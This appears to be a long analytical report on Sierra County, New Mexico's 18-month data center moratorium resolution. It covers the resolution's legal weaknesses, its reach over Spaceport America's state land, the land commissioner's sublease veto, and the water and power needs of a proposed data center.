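Anderson, who had taken a rumor to the commissioners in June, called the vote "a victory for ordinary people under extraordinary circumstances." Jones told the meeting that he had concerns about how the moratorium was written but supported it because he was worried about water and electricity.

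## What does the resolution say, and how binding is it?

Neither of the main reports on the July 21 meeting explains what troubled Jones about the wording, but he had good reason to worry. The signed text of Resolution 2026-51 is much clearer about the commissioners' opinion of data centers than about what the county will do to stop one. The resolution began as a statement of protest, and the commissioners turned it into a moratorium by removing a few adjectives from the draft and adding two paragraphs.

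### The findings and the opposition

Most of the resolution is findings, the reasons a governing body gives for acting. The Sierra County Commission begins by citing two state statutes as its authority. One authorizes the commissioners to exercise the county's powers, and the other grants the general power to protect residents.

Many of the findings concern water. The commissioners describe the county's supply as finite and "increasingly scarce," point to prolonged drought and growing demand for groundwater, and call preserving the supply a "compelling public interest." They also want to protect farming, ranching, the environment and the county's rural character. They write that data centers often need a great deal of water for cooling and extraordinary amounts of power.

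The findings contain no measurements, such as groundwater levels, and no estimate of the water or power that the Spaceport project would use. This matters little in a measure meant to allow time for study, because the commissioners needed only a reason to look into the subject. It would matter more if they relied on the same findings to refuse a particular project, especially one with closed-loop cooling. Their concern about drought was real, and the Sierra County Commission scheduled a special meeting for August 7 on declaring a local disaster because of historically low water at Elephant Butte Reservoir.

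The commissioners reaffirm their support for the Spaceport and welcome more investment in spaceflight, manufacturing, research, testing and "other compatible industries." The data center's backers might have argued that it belongs on that list, because the Spaceport's spokesman had described it as a testing and demonstration facility. But in the next paragraph the commissioners declare "firm opposition" to data centers in the county, specifically including the one proposed at the Spaceport. They don't name Green Data, Aetherion or Jason Bak.

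That declaration could cause the county trouble if a data center developer ever needed a hearing before the commissioners, because the developer could cite it as evidence that the commissioners had made up their minds before seeing an application.

The draft's only order to county staff is to send out copies. The recipients include the Environment Department, the Economic Development Department and the Office of the State Engineer, which administers water rights. The commissioners ask those with jurisdiction over the project to weigh its effects on water, farming and the power supply, and to consider cooling technology that uses little or no water, which Bak said he was offering.

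### The moratorium clause

The moratorium is in the last paragraph before the signatures. It covers "the approval or support of any data center development within Sierra County," lasts 18 months and applies "to the extent permitted by law."

The word "any" is new. The draft in the Sierra County Commission's meeting packet was aimed at "large-scale" data centers, and its findings referred to "modern hyperscale" ones. The commissioners removed those words from the findings and the statement of opposition but left "large-scale" in the title. A landowner with a small project could cite the title to argue that the moratorium doesn't apply, but courts usually give more weight to the operative words, and the deletions suggest that the commissioners meant to cover data centers of every size. They evidently edited in a hurry, as one finding now refers to data centers "in Sierra" instead of "in Sierra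 County."

The resolution does not define "data center." Read literally, the clause might cover a hospital's server room or a telephone company's equipment building. Santa Fe County avoided most of that problem by setting a threshold of one megawatt. The Sierra County commissioners presumably did not mean to cover server rooms, but staff who received an application would have to guess which facilities count.

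The phrase "to the extent permitted by law" protects the county in court because it keeps the commissioners from claiming power they lack, but it leaves open how much power they have. According to the Sierra County Citizen, Hopkins's motion was to block data centers on private land. The signed clause instead covers the whole county, although the commissioners acknowledge in an earlier finding that they have no regulatory authority over development on Spaceport property.

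The clause doesn't identify which official must stop doing what, either. The *Resolution Imposing Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) from Prowers County, Colorado, is more precise. It bars the county's board from accepting, reviewing or acting on any application for a data center in unincorporated areas for six months, and it allows the board to extend the halt to finish amending its land-use code.

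Sierra County's clause also has no penalty, and its provisions for study are weak. The stated purpose of the delay is to give the commissioners time to "conduct or obtain" comprehensive studies of many subjects, including most of the concerns in the findings, emergency services, economic effects and alternative cooling. They would then consider whether the county needs new ordinances, regulations or policies. But the commissioners don't order anyone to carry out the studies, and they provide no committee, budget or reporting date. By contrast, Socorro County began forming an advisory committee of experts and residents when it adopted its moratorium, Bowling reported.

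The county also has fewer people to do the work than it once did. Sierra County (2022) disbanded its seven-member planning commission by ordinance, saying it had struggled for 13 years to fill the seats and that the commission delayed applicants. County administrators took over its duties.

### What a data center would need from the county

In most counties with zoning, a data center would need the county's approval. Zoning divides land into districts and limits what owners may build in each, so a developer often has to ask for a change of district or a special permit, which the county can stop granting.

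Sierra County had no zoning ordinance when it wrote its comprehensive plan (Sierra County, 2018). I found no later one, and abolishing the planning commission did not move the county toward adopting one. The plan lists the county's other land-use ordinances, which cover subdivisions, floodplains, manufactured housing, illegal waste disposal and economic development. None of them requires a general permit for industrial buildings.

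The state issues building permits outside the cities. The county has no building department, and applications go to New Mexico's Construction Industries Division, according to Jaspector's *County Building Permits* (2026), an unofficial guide. A county resolution does not bind that agency.

If the county wants to create a permit of its own, the safest course is to adopt zoning first. Maloney and O'Dowd (1969), then the state's attorney general and deputy attorney general, advised in *Opinion No. 69-74* that Lincoln County could require building permits outside its municipalities if it had a zoning ordinance, but not without one. The opinion is advisory and old, and the legislature has since given counties the general powers of municipalities, except where the law limits them. Counties may therefore now be able to require such permits without zoning.

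A data center might still need other county approvals. Dividing a parcel requires subdivision review or an exemption, and the Sierra County Commission had two exemption claims on its agenda the day it adopted the moratorium. A site in a flood zone would be subject to the floodplain rules. In June the commissioners approved a road department permit for placing infrastructure, so a developer might need that permit to run a cable or pipe along a county road.

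The word "support" may therefore matter more than "approval." New Mexico's Local Economic Development Act lets local governments help private businesses with public money or property, and Sierra County has passed ordinances under it for two companies that use the Spaceport, SpinLaunch and AeroVironment. In the summer of 2026, the commissioners were taking steps to repeal both ordinances. Companies have no right to such help, and the county does not need zoning to refuse it.

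On paper, the moratorium applies mainly to private land outside the cities, which the comprehensive plan puts at 668,371 acres, about a quarter of the county. Federal agencies manage nearly two-thirds of the county, including more than half a million acres of military land, and most of the remaining land belongs to the state.

### Resolution or ordinance?

The moratorium's second legal problem is that it is a resolution, not an ordinance. In it, the commissioners rely on section 4-37-1 of the state's statutes for their power to protect the county. That section allows a board of county commissioners to "make and publish any ordinance" to carry out the power. The commissioners know this, because they cited the same section in the ordinance that abolished the county's planning commission and noted there that counties may adopt ordinances to use these powers.

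New Mexico requires a county to publish the title and a general summary of a proposed ordinance in a newspaper at least two weeks before the final vote, which gives landowners a chance to object before the county restricts what they can do. An ordinance normally takes effect 30 days after the county records it, and a court can punish violations. A resolution doesn't require this notice, and state law doesn't attach those penalties to it. For zoning, state law also requires a public hearing with at least 15 days' published notice.

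The July agenda shows the ordinary procedure. Before the commissioners could repeal SpinLaunch's ordinance, they had to tell staff to publish its title and subject. If they had done the same for a data center ordinance that day, they could have passed it at the August 18 meeting, four weeks later.

The county had shown in June that it could act faster, when it banned fireworks by emergency ordinance. The drought made that emergency easy to justify, and state law specifically allows fireworks restrictions. An emergency ordinance against a data center that had no lease would have been much harder to justify.

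One defense of the resolution is that it regulates the county rather than landowners. A governing body can state by resolution how it intends to use its discretion, so the county needed no ordinance if the "approval or support" clause means only that the commissioners won't help data centers or grant them favors. This is the most natural reading of the clause, and it makes the measure lawful but weak. The commissioners could also abandon the policy by a simple vote.

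The other defense is that a county's general powers include the power to pause development while it writes rules, whatever form the measure takes. That argument is weaker in a county with no zoning to revise and no general permit to withhold. No reported New Mexico decision seems to address whether such a county can impose a development moratorium by resolution alone, and no court has ruled on Sierra County's moratorium. But the wording of section 4-37-1 favors a landowner who argues that a binding restriction required an ordinance.

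Even an ordinance is enforceable only if the county had the power to pass it. In an opinion published by NMOneSource, the state's online legal library, a New Mexico attorney general reviewed land-use plans and ordinances from several counties, including Sierra, that were meant to limit state and federal control of public land. The attorney general concluded that the ordinances had no legal effect on either public or private land because they conflicted with higher law.

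The resolution commits the county not to approve or support a data center, but it doesn't prohibit anyone from building one. The press did not dwell on these limits. *Sierra County Commissioners pass 18-month data center ban* (D'Ammassa, 2026) suggests a prohibition in its headline.

### The agenda problem

How the commissioners adopted the moratorium is also open to question. New Mexico's Open Meetings Act requires a public body to make available an agenda listing specific items of business at least 72 hours before a regular meeting. Except in an emergency, the body may act only on items on that agenda. An action that breaks these rules is invalid.

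The July 21 agenda listed only a resolution opposing large-scale data centers, with no reference to a moratorium.

The county can argue that the commissioners acted on the listed item because they passed a resolution with the same number on the same subject. Public bodies routinely amend proposals after hearing from residents, and public comment would have little point if they could adopt only the exact text in the packet. The notice also largely served its purpose, since the meeting drew a large crowd and Nate Stephens argued directly against a moratorium.

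A challenger's best reply is that the agenda gave people who stayed home no warning of an 18-month halt covering data centers of any size. Someone planning a two-megawatt data center on private land could have read the agenda and reasonably concluded that the commissioners were about to express an opinion on much larger projects. Bowling's description of the amendment as a surprise would support this argument.

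The challenger probably has the better case if the resolution restricts landowners, and the county has the better case if it only sets the county's own policy. A court would have to decide which reading is right, and none has. The commissioners could remove most of the doubt by listing the moratorium clearly on a new agenda and voting again. The commission's August 18 agenda included the July minutes for approval, but approving minutes only confirms what happened at a meeting and doesn't fix a defective notice.

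### Property rights and temporary halts

A landowner might also bring a federal claim under the Fifth Amendment, which requires governments to pay when they take private property for public use. A regulation can amount to a taking if it goes too far.

The leading case on moratoria is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2002. The agency had stopped nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a regional plan. Landowners argued that the agency automatically owed them compensation because they had lost all economic use of their land during that time.

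The justices rejected an automatic rule by six votes to three. They held that courts should weigh the circumstances of each case, including the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing and the character of the government's action. They added that a moratorium of more than a year may deserve special skepticism, but declined to treat every longer delay as unconstitutional.

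Sierra County's 18-month moratorium exceeds the one-year mark but is little more than half as long as the Tahoe moratorium. It is also much narrower. A rancher who can't build a data center can still graze cattle, build a house or sell the land, so a claim for compensation would be weak unless the owner had already spent heavily on a project.

If Sierra County let the 18 months pass without studying anything, though, that could count against it, because it would have trouble explaining why it needed the time. In the Tahoe case, the trial court found that the planning agency had worked diligently and in good faith, and the delay produced a plan. *Tahoe-Sierra* also concerns only compensation and doesn't give a county any power that state law withholds.

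A developer has already sued over a county moratorium in Hill County, Texas. According to *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026), the developer had spent more than 16 months and nearly $1 million on plans for a 1,235-megawatt data center there, and held contractual rights to buy more than 800 acres at an average of about $100,000 an acre. The county's commissioners adopted the moratorium 3–2 on May 12, and the developer sued 15 days later. These are one side's allegations, but they show why a company might sue. No developer is known to have a comparable investment in private land in Sierra County.

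### A five-megawatt data center in 2027

Suppose a landowner outside the cities wants to put a five-megawatt data center on private land in 2027. It would be about the size of one of the two buildings discussed for the Spaceport in August. At Santa Fe County's rate of 1,000 homes per megawatt, it would use as much electricity as 5,000 homes but would still be far smaller than a hyperscale center. The moratorium covers it because of the word "any." The table shows where the moratorium would make a difference, assuming the county has not passed new rules by then.

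| What the project might need | Who decides | Likely effect of the moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning approval | No one, without a zoning ordinance | None |
| Building permit | State Construction Industries Division | None directly |
| Subdivision approval, if the owner divides the land | County | The county might refuse, but the owner could challenge it |
| Floodplain approval, if the site is in a flood zone | County | The county might refuse, but the owner could challenge it |
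| Permit to place a cable or pipe along a county road | County | Delay or refusal |
| Public money or other incentives | County | Refusal, with little chance of a successful challenge |

The moratorium may not stop a project if the owner has a single parcel on dry ground, needs nothing from the road department and asks for no public money. The owner would still need power, water and any applicable state permits, but these would not come from the county. State officials might ask the county to confirm that the site complies with local rules. If staff cited the moratorium and refused to sign, the owner could ask a judge which local rule the project broke.

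The county has more leverage if the owner divides the land. If the owner's application meets every requirement of the subdivision ordinance and the county denies it solely because of the moratorium, the owner would argue that a resolution can't suspend an ordinance, which is the usual rule in local government law. The county would have to show that the ordinance already allowed it to consider the new use of the land. A judge might well side with the owner, but winning could take much of the time left on the moratorium.

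The delay itself might be enough to stop a developer, because lenders and customers dislike legal uncertainty and a company choosing between counties could easily go elsewhere. Land commissioner Stephanie Garcia Richard has also given the resolution more practical force than its text provides. According to Bowling, she said in September that she would not approve the Aetherion sublease while the moratorium remained in effect.

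### Before and after January 2028

The resolution contains neither a start date nor an end date. Counted from its adoption, the 18 months end on January 21, 2028.

The county has made little visible use of the moratorium period. The August 18 agenda included an instruction to publish the title of an ordinance on another subject, but no data center study or ordinance. The Sierra County Commission's special meeting on September 4 was about property tax rates. No study, draft ordinance or lawsuit over the moratorium has become public since the vote. Staff could be gathering information outside the agendas, but they have no deadline for sharing it.

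The commissioners could let the moratorium expire, which would leave the county with no rules for data centers, as in July 2026. They could also extend it by another resolution, because the text doesn't forbid an extension. That would keep the moratorium in effect but wouldn't fix its legal weaknesses, and each extension would be harder to justify if the county had produced no studies during the first 18 months.

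An ordinance would do more than the resolution. The commissioners could define a data center, set a size threshold, require a permit and make approval depend on limits for water, power and noise. They could adopt zoning for the whole county or try a narrower ordinance under their general powers. The narrower ordinance would probably be easier to pass in a county without zoning, but a developer might argue that it was in effect zoning and needed the same notice and hearing.

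To have an ordinance in force by January 21, 2028, the commissioners would have to adopt and record it by about December 22, 2027, because of the 30-day wait. They would also have to publish its title at least two weeks before the vote. Since they usually meet once a month, they would need to finish the studies and start this process by November 2027.

The state legislature may act before Sierra County's moratorium expires, since its 60-day session begins in January 2027, a year before that date. Gentin and Bates (2026), in *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session*, report that lawmakers are working out how long a statewide moratorium should last and what rules should follow it. A state law could bind landowners without the doubts about county power, but it could also limit what rules the county can add.

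## Does the moratorium apply to Spaceport America?

The Sierra County Commission and the state's land commissioner disagree about whether the moratorium applies to Spaceport America. The county, surprisingly, took the narrower view of its own power, acknowledging in Resolution 2026-51 that it has "no regulatory authority over development occurring upon Spaceport America property." Six weeks later, land commissioner Stephanie Garcia Richard, whose office manages that property for the state, wrote that the moratorium applies there.

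The local accounts are no more consistent. After the July vote, the Sierra County Citizen reported that the moratorium covered only private land and would not prevent a data center at the Spaceport. In the same article, Paxon said the Spaceport Authority would need the county commission's approval to build one. In August, the paper reported as fact that the moratorium left out smaller data centers on state land, but that a project at the Spaceport would need approval from the county commission, the State Land Office and the Authority. Neither article gives a legal basis for requiring the county's approval.

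Much of the confusion comes from conflating the county's power over state land with the State Land Office's power over subleases. In New Mexico, a county's rules almost certainly don't bind state land, but the State Land Office can almost certainly refuse a sublease whatever the county's powers are. Garcia Richard was therefore probably wrong about the moratorium's legal reach, but she could stop the project anyway.

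### County rules on state land

The leading case, *City of Santa Fe v. Armijo* (1981), involved an earlier land commissioner, Alex Armijo, who kept an oil field pumping rig on the grounds of the State Land Office building in Santa Fe. He had no permit under the city's historic district ordinances, so the city and several neighborhood associations sued him. They won in the district court but lost in the state supreme court. Riordan wrote in the opinion that a city has no inherent right to control state land. It can zone that land only if a statute expressly gives it the power, and courts resolve any reasonable doubt against the city.

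Santa Fe had relied on a state law about historic districts. The court didn't decide whether that law covered state land, because the city had passed its ordinances four years before the law existed and had never properly reenacted them. Justice Dan Sosa agreed with the result but thought the law's broad wording did cover state land. He and the majority agreed that a city's power to regulate state land had to come from the legislature, but they differed over how plainly the legislature must grant it.

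Armijo's rig was on state property because the state wanted it there. Aetherion is a private company that wanted to run a business, and courts in some other states have applied local zoning to public land in commercial use. Bivins (1991), in *City of Albuquerque v. Jackson Bros*, cited such decisions from Arizona and Maryland but left the question open in New Mexico. The dispute was over a motel's 55-foot sign, more than twice the height Albuquerque allowed, which stood partly on the motel's land and partly on a state highway right-of-way. The state court of appeals let the city enforce its limit on the private part but declined to rule on the part in the right-of-way because the state was not a party to the case.

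Ten years later, the same court answered the question in *County of Santa Fe v. Milagro Wireless, LLC* (Bustamante, 2001). Milagro Wireless had put up a cell phone tower on state land beside Interstate 25, with the state Highway Department's approval but in violation of Santa Fe County's zoning. The county argued that a commercial business should not share the state's immunity. The court rejected the argument, noting that the state supreme court had already abandoned the distinction between a government's public functions and its commercial ones. County zoning therefore can't override the state's control of its land, whether the land is used "by the state or by a private entity with the state's approval."

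The decision is also awkward for Sierra County because its commissioners cite section 4-37-1 of the state's statutes, the same section Santa Fe County had relied on. The court held that this section gives counties no express authority to enforce zoning on state land.

Sierra County could reply that a moratorium isn't zoning, but Udall and Kulseth (1994) rejected a similar argument in *Opinion No. 94-01*, the attorney general's review of public-land ordinances from Sierra and other counties. They concluded that the ordinances, whatever the counties called them, were zoning because they regulated land use. They also found nothing in the zoning statutes that expressly lets counties regulate state land. An attorney general's opinion doesn't bind a court, but the later *Milagro* decision supports the same conclusion.

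A more promising argument for the county comes from the 2015 case *Village of Logan v. Eastern New Mexico Water Utility Authority*. Neither the village nor the water authority outranked the other, so the court examined the powers the legislature had given each and asked whether the legislature intended one's zoning to govern the other's activities. The annotation in Justia's *2020 New Mexico Statutes* (2020) limits this test to "co-equal political subdivisions of the state." To use it, Sierra County would have to show that the Spaceport Authority is its equal. But the Authority's founding statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, makes it a state agency, and the state also owns the land.

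That status also means the Authority doesn't need a statutory exemption from county rules. State land is exempt by default, so the county would have to find a clause that removes the exemption.

An opponent might also argue that the Authority has no power to host a data center at all. The Spaceport Development Act, as published by the New Mexico Legislature, lets the Authority lease "space-related projects," and a data center that runs on solar panels is not obviously one. The Authority could cite its power to create programs that expand high-technology opportunities in the state. The New Mexico Spaceport Authority's *Non-Aerospace Customer, Partner and Merchandise Selection* (2016) is a rule for choosing customers from other industries, so the Authority evidently believes it can have them.

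Winning that argument might stop a data center, but it wouldn't give the county jurisdiction. Santa Fe County made a similar argument about the Highway Department and cell phone towers, and the court called the department's powers irrelevant to the county's powers.

The immunity ends at the property line, as the motel's owners found. The plan described in August was for a site "at or near" the Spaceport, in the Citizen's words. If Bak put the buildings on a neighboring ranch, or ran a solar field or cable across the boundary, the moratorium would apply to whatever was outside the Spaceport, to whatever extent it binds private land.

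### How the land commissioner's consent works

The Authority holds the Spaceport under what the State Land Office calls a business lease. The New Mexico State Land Office's *Business Leasing* (2001) is the regulation that governs such leases, and each new lease incorporates the office's rules in force when it is issued. A data center would have to go through these steps:

1. The Authority and the company negotiate a sublease. They can settle every term, but the sublease is void without the land commissioner's approval.
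2. The Authority applies for that approval under oath and pays a fee. The company can't apply for itself, and the commissioner can't approve the application if the Authority is breaking the terms of its own lease.
3. The commissioner approves the sublease, refuses it or attaches conditions that serve the trust. Her approval must be in writing, and it covers only what she expressly approves.
4. The commissioner decides whether to allow the improvements, meaning buildings, roads, equipment and anything else the company wants to install. The regulation doesn't oblige her to approve any.
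5. If a lender wants a mortgage on the improvements, the commissioner has to approve that too.

The commissioner can veto a project because it can't proceed without her signature. She doesn't have to prove that it is harmful or breaks a county rule. Even if she consents to the sublease, she can block the project by refusing to approve the buildings.

A company that built without consent would put the Authority at risk as well as itself. The commissioner could notify the Authority of a breach and terminate its lease if it didn't fix the problem within 30 days. That would normally end every sublease at the Spaceport, including those of the rocket companies. A commissioner is unlikely to go that far over a small data center, but the Authority has good reason to avoid the risk.

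The Authority's older contracts, such as UP Aerospace's lease, follow the same pattern. Its contract with another rocket company, EXOS Aerospace, began in 2016 and was slightly looser (New Mexico Spaceport Authority, 2018). EXOS could use the shared facilities in the launch area immediately, but it could not lease its own ground or start paying rent until the commissioner agreed.

The EXOS contract also limits the company to uses that an aerospace business needs and rules out all "other purposes whatsoever." The permitted uses include "technology demonstrations," a phrase close to the Spaceport spokesman's description of the data center as a demonstration facility. But a company outside aerospace could not have used that contract as it stood, so Aetherion would have needed different terms, which the commissioner would also have had to approve.

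The regulation lets a commissioner pre-approve certain subleases and improvements in the main lease, which could exempt them from the veto. The Authority's 2025 lease allows it to grant long-term subleases and might include such a pre-approval. But the Authority's director, Scott McLaughlin, told Bowling that he would abide by Garcia Richard's letter, when he could have said that he didn't need her permission. This suggests that any pre-approval doesn't cover a data center.

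### The September 3 letter

In the passages of the letter that Bowling quotes, Garcia Richard wrote, "Simply put, I will not be approving any data centers," and said this included the Aetherion sublease. She separately stated her office's position that the county's moratorium is "applicable to proposed activities at Spaceport America."

The first statement is a landlord's decision, and it holds up even if the moratorium doesn't apply to the Spaceport. The second is harder to defend. If Garcia Richard meant that the moratorium binds state land by its own force, she was contradicting *Milagro* and also *Armijo*, a case her office had won 45 years earlier. She would also have been claiming more authority for the county than the commissioners had claimed.

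She may have meant that the lease makes the moratorium apply, since a landlord can impose restrictions by contract that a county has no legal power to impose. Under the New Mexico State Land Office's regulation, a commissioner may restrict the use of trust land by adopting limits from local land-use rules, and a lease for developing land may require the tenant to get local approval of its plans first. The passages Bowling quotes don't cite a lease term, but Sulome Anderson of Project Consequences said the State Land Office had made clear that "the contractual requirements matter." She may have been referring to a clause of this kind.

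The clause would need careful wording to have that effect. The contracts with UP Aerospace and EXOS both include local ordinances and rules among the relevant laws, but only those "applicable to the Spaceport." That phrase doesn't help the county, because the dispute is over whether its moratorium applies. A clause requiring tenants to follow county rules as if the land were private would be much stronger. Even then, the Authority could point out that the commissioners disclaimed any regulatory authority over the Spaceport and limited the moratorium "to the extent permitted by law."

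The most defensible reading is that the county's moratorium "applies" at the Spaceport because Garcia Richard, as landlord, chose to honor it. The commissioners had sent her office the resolution, and she was free to treat their opposition as a good reason to refuse.

A contract might also explain Paxon's claim that the Authority would need the county commission's approval. Ex Terra reported that the county signed the 2025 lease alongside the Authority. If the county is a tenant, it might have to join any application for a sublease, and could then block one by refusing to sign. Paxon can't have been relying on the county's regulatory power, because the resolution he voted for that day disclaims it. However, the evidence that the county signed the lease is mixed, and the commissioners would probably have mentioned such a useful right in a resolution opposing the project.

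The speaker at the August 19 meeting who said state land should have nothing to do with the county, presumably Prendamano, also complained, "But you're basing your decision on Sierra County." The transcript quoted by the Sierra County Citizen doesn't show whom he was addressing. But he spoke two weeks before the letter, so someone with a say in the project was apparently already treating the county's opposition as an obstacle.

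He had a good legal argument if he meant that the county can't regulate the Spaceport. But as the owner, the state also has the right to choose the Spaceport's tenants, and it may consider the views of people who live nearby.

Anderson welcomed the letter because it "closes the loophole that some apparently hoped existed." She added that a developer couldn't evade the community by moving its project to state land. She was right for now, but the gap in the county's power over state land remains. The project is blocked because one official refuses to consent to it.

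McLaughlin avoided the legal dispute. He called the State Land Office and the county "partners" and said he wanted to do what was best for the county, the state and the Spaceport's customers. He gave up little by saying so, because he needed the commissioner's signature whether or not he agreed with her about the moratorium. His answer also left him free to resume talks once any applicable moratoria expired.

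### Could anyone overturn the refusal?

The Authority would be best placed to challenge the moratorium, since it is the tenant and the only party that can apply for the sublease, but it has agreed to comply. Aetherion would be in a weaker position because it has no lease with the state and no right to one.

The best argument against the refusal is that trust land is supposed to earn money. The regulation lists revenue first among its objectives. Garcia Richard ruled out every data center in advance, apparently without considering what any particular company would pay or how much harm it would do.

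The commissioner's defenders could answer that the same regulation also lists the protection of trust land and gives her wide discretion. They could add that she was considering a specific proposal from a developer who had never built a data center. Those are sensible reasons for a landlord to say no, though they don't appear in the passages Bowling quotes.

The refusal would be most vulnerable in court if Garcia Richard had refused solely because she believed the moratorium required her to. Courts usually defer to officials on matters of judgment but not on questions of law, and a judge who found that she had misread the law could send the matter back to her. She could then use her own judgment to refuse again, so a lawsuit might get Aetherion a better explanation but still no land.

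### How long the refusal can last

The quoted passages give no end date for the refusal. Organ Mountain News, in its summary above Bowling's article, described the refusal as lasting only as long as the moratorium, and McLaughlin seems to have understood the letter in much the same way. If they are right, the refusal ends with the moratorium on January 21, 2028, unless the county extends the moratorium. If Garcia Richard meant what she wrote literally, she would not approve a data center even if the county repealed the moratorium.

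In either case, Garcia Richard's letter doesn't bind the next land commissioner. The office was on the ballot in November 2026, and a new commissioner could approve a sublease while the moratorium was still in effect. Under *Milagro*, the state's approval would exempt a private tenant from county zoning. A new commissioner who shared Garcia Richard's views could also keep refusing data centers long after the moratorium had expired.

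The State Land Office has more durable options than a letter. It amended its leasing regulation in 2016 and 2019, and could do so again to bar data centers from trust land or set conditions for them. A later commissioner could reverse the change, but only by amending the regulation again. The office could also negotiate a restriction into the Spaceport's lease, which would last as long as the lease did unless both sides agreed to remove it. The Authority would have to agree, and it has little reason to give up possible customers when it is short of money.

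A new commissioner would not be enough to revive the project, because the Authority would still have to apply. The governor appoints most of the voting members of the Authority's board, so Lujan Grisham's successor could gradually make it more or less interested in data centers.

The Authority's lease runs until 2065, and each new commissioner can reconsider what the last one refused, so a developer can wait for one who agrees. An approval is much harder to reverse. Once a commissioner has signed a long sublease and a company has built on the land, later commissioners would generally need a breach of the sublease's terms to end it early. Residents who want to keep data centers out of the Spaceport therefore need every commissioner to refuse.

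## Could the project have supplied its own water and power?

The small data center discussed on August 19 could probably have supplied its own cooling water, but the planned solar panels would have generated only about a fifth of the electricity it needed.

In June, Spaceport spokesman Charles Hurley told the Sierra County Citizen that on-site solar would "minimize reliance on the local power grid," which did not rule out buying power. By August, the Sierra County Citizen was describing a more ambitious plan, in which the project would run on solar energy and batteries and take its coolant water from the air.

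### The county's water in 2026

The commissioners voted when Elephant Butte Reservoir was almost empty. It held 1.4 percent of its capacity on July 27, its lowest level since 1971, according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Elephant Butte Reservoir Runs Low* (2026). The region had been in extreme drought for several years, and the snow at the river's headwaters had melted earlier than in any year on record.

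The reservoir had been about 11.5 percent full on May 20. Part of the summer drop was routine, because downstream farmers take water from the reservoir until the releases stop, which in 2026 was after July 28. But after the drop, it was also much lower than a year earlier, when it was 3.8 percent full in late August, according to Western Water's *Still at 1.4%* (2026).

In August a consultant warned the Elephant Butte Irrigation District, which supplies those farmers, to expect another very poor year, according to Willis's *EBID told to expect ‘critically low’ water supply in 2027* (2026). County officials credited storms when the reservoir reached 6.1 percent full on October 30, according to Calibre 800's *HASTA EL TOPE LA PRESA DEL ELEFANTE* (2026). By November 26 it was 14.4 percent full and held more than ten times as much water as in late August, according to Water Data for Texas' *Elephant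 Butte Lake* (2026). The consultant's forecast may prove too pessimistic, although the reservoir is still very low.

The reservoir is a good measure of the drought, but a data center would probably use water from another source. An interstate compact governs the reservoir's water, which goes to irrigation and El Paso. The Spaceport pumps groundwater from the Jornada del Muerto, the basin to the east.

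State geologists studied that groundwater with money from the Spaceport Authority. *Hydrogeology of central Jornada del Muerto* (Newton, Kludt and colleagues, 2015) describes a shallow system less than 200 feet down and a larger, deeper one. The shallow system refills quickly with runoff from local storms but can also shrink quickly in a drought. The deep system holds older water, and the geologists did not know its thickness. They measured wells in May and October 2013, before and after a September in which more than two years' worth of rain fell. Those measurements show how the wells respond to a storm, but they can't confirm or refute residents' July claim that groundwater levels were falling.

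The study is more helpful on the hot springs in Truth or Consequences, which several residents wanted to protect. Most groundwater in the central part of the basin flows south, away from the town. The flow divides near Engle, where the developer wanted 50 acres, and water north and west of the divide moves toward the reservoir. A large well there could intercept some of it. The study contains no evidence that pumping at the Spaceport would drain the hot springs, but the geologists weren't asked to investigate this.

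Much of the water also needs treatment. Groundwater in the region ranges from fresh to saltier than seawater, according to GeoKB. The Spaceport runs a reverse osmosis plant, which forces water through a membrane and leaves a saltier stream behind. The New Mexico Environment Department's *Domestic and Industrial Groundwater Discharge Permits* (2026) lists the plant's discharge as 700 gallons a day. Such plants commonly turn half to three-quarters of their intake into usable water, so if the permit figure reflects normal operation, the Spaceport makes roughly 700 to 2,100 gallons of treated water a day. That small output supports commissioner Sandy Jones's remark that the Spaceport barely had enough water for its own operations.

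The Spaceport is trying to improve the water system. *Spaceport America Overview* (McLaughlin, 2025) listed $15 million of sitewide water work for 2027. In January 2026, the New Mexico Spaceport Authority also requested $200,000 for monitoring stations at the reverse osmosis wells and related infrastructure. Its *Capital Improvements Funding Request* (2026) described the stations as an unforeseen requirement of state regulators.

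Few neighbors would notice if the Spaceport pumped somewhat more groundwater. The New Mexico Environment Department's *Public Involvement Plan* (2024) counts nine people within four miles of the plant. The FAA's *Final EIS for the Spaceport America Commercial Launch Site* predicted a small drop in groundwater in the immediate vicinity and no significant effect overall. But that review dates from 2008 and covers rockets, visitors and ranching, not an evaporatively cooled data center, whose water demand would have been very different.

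### Evaporative and closed-loop cooling

A building that draws five megawatts has to get rid of almost five megawatts of heat. In 11,000 square feet, the size given in August, that is like running a 1,500-watt space heater on about every three square feet of floor.

In an evaporative system, warm water from the building trickles through a tower while fans blow air past it. Some of the water evaporates and cools the rest, which goes back to the computers. Each gallon that evaporates carries off about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat. At full load, a five-megawatt building cooled only this way would evaporate about 47,000 gallons a day, or 17 million gallons (about 53 acre-feet) a year. Towers also drain some water to keep minerals from building up, but they use less in cool weather, when outside air can provide some of the cooling.

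The Spaceport's treatment plant could not supply 47,000 gallons a day. Even at the high end of the estimate above, it produces less than a twentieth of that.

A closed-loop system carries the heat away in liquid that stays inside sealed pipes. Outside the building, fans blow air over the pipes, as in a car radiator, or a chiller uses a compressor to push the heat out, as in a refrigerator. Fans can't cool the liquid below the temperature of the outside air, so on a hot desert afternoon the chiller may have to remove much of the heat.

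This is why a closed-loop system can use more electricity. Latitude Media's *Bringing back evaporative cooling for data centers* quotes an estimate that returning to evaporation can cut the energy used for cooling by as much as 75 percent. If the chillers for one of the Spaceport buildings averaged one megawatt, an evaporative system might need only a quarter of a megawatt. That would save about 6,600 megawatt-hours a year but consume millions of gallons of water. The closed loop is a sensible choice in a desert with plenty of sun and very little water.

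A closed-loop cooling system can still use a lot of water, however. Some data centers circulate sealed coolant past the computers and then pass the heat to an outdoor tower that cools by evaporating water. The developer's claim that the system would need only one fill makes sense only if the outdoor equipment cools without evaporating water. A county reviewing the project would need details of that equipment, which the published accounts don't describe.

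The August figure was about 15,000 gallons of coolant water for each building. A speaker said workers would top the system off regularly and flush it every 10 to 15 years. He called the additives food grade but said the used liquid would contain plastic, metal and lead, at levels far below environmental limits. The developer could not assume it could dispose of 15,000 gallons of used coolant on the ground, because the Spaceport's permit for 700 gallons a day of salty water was still pending in January 2026, more than a year after the state began the public notice process.

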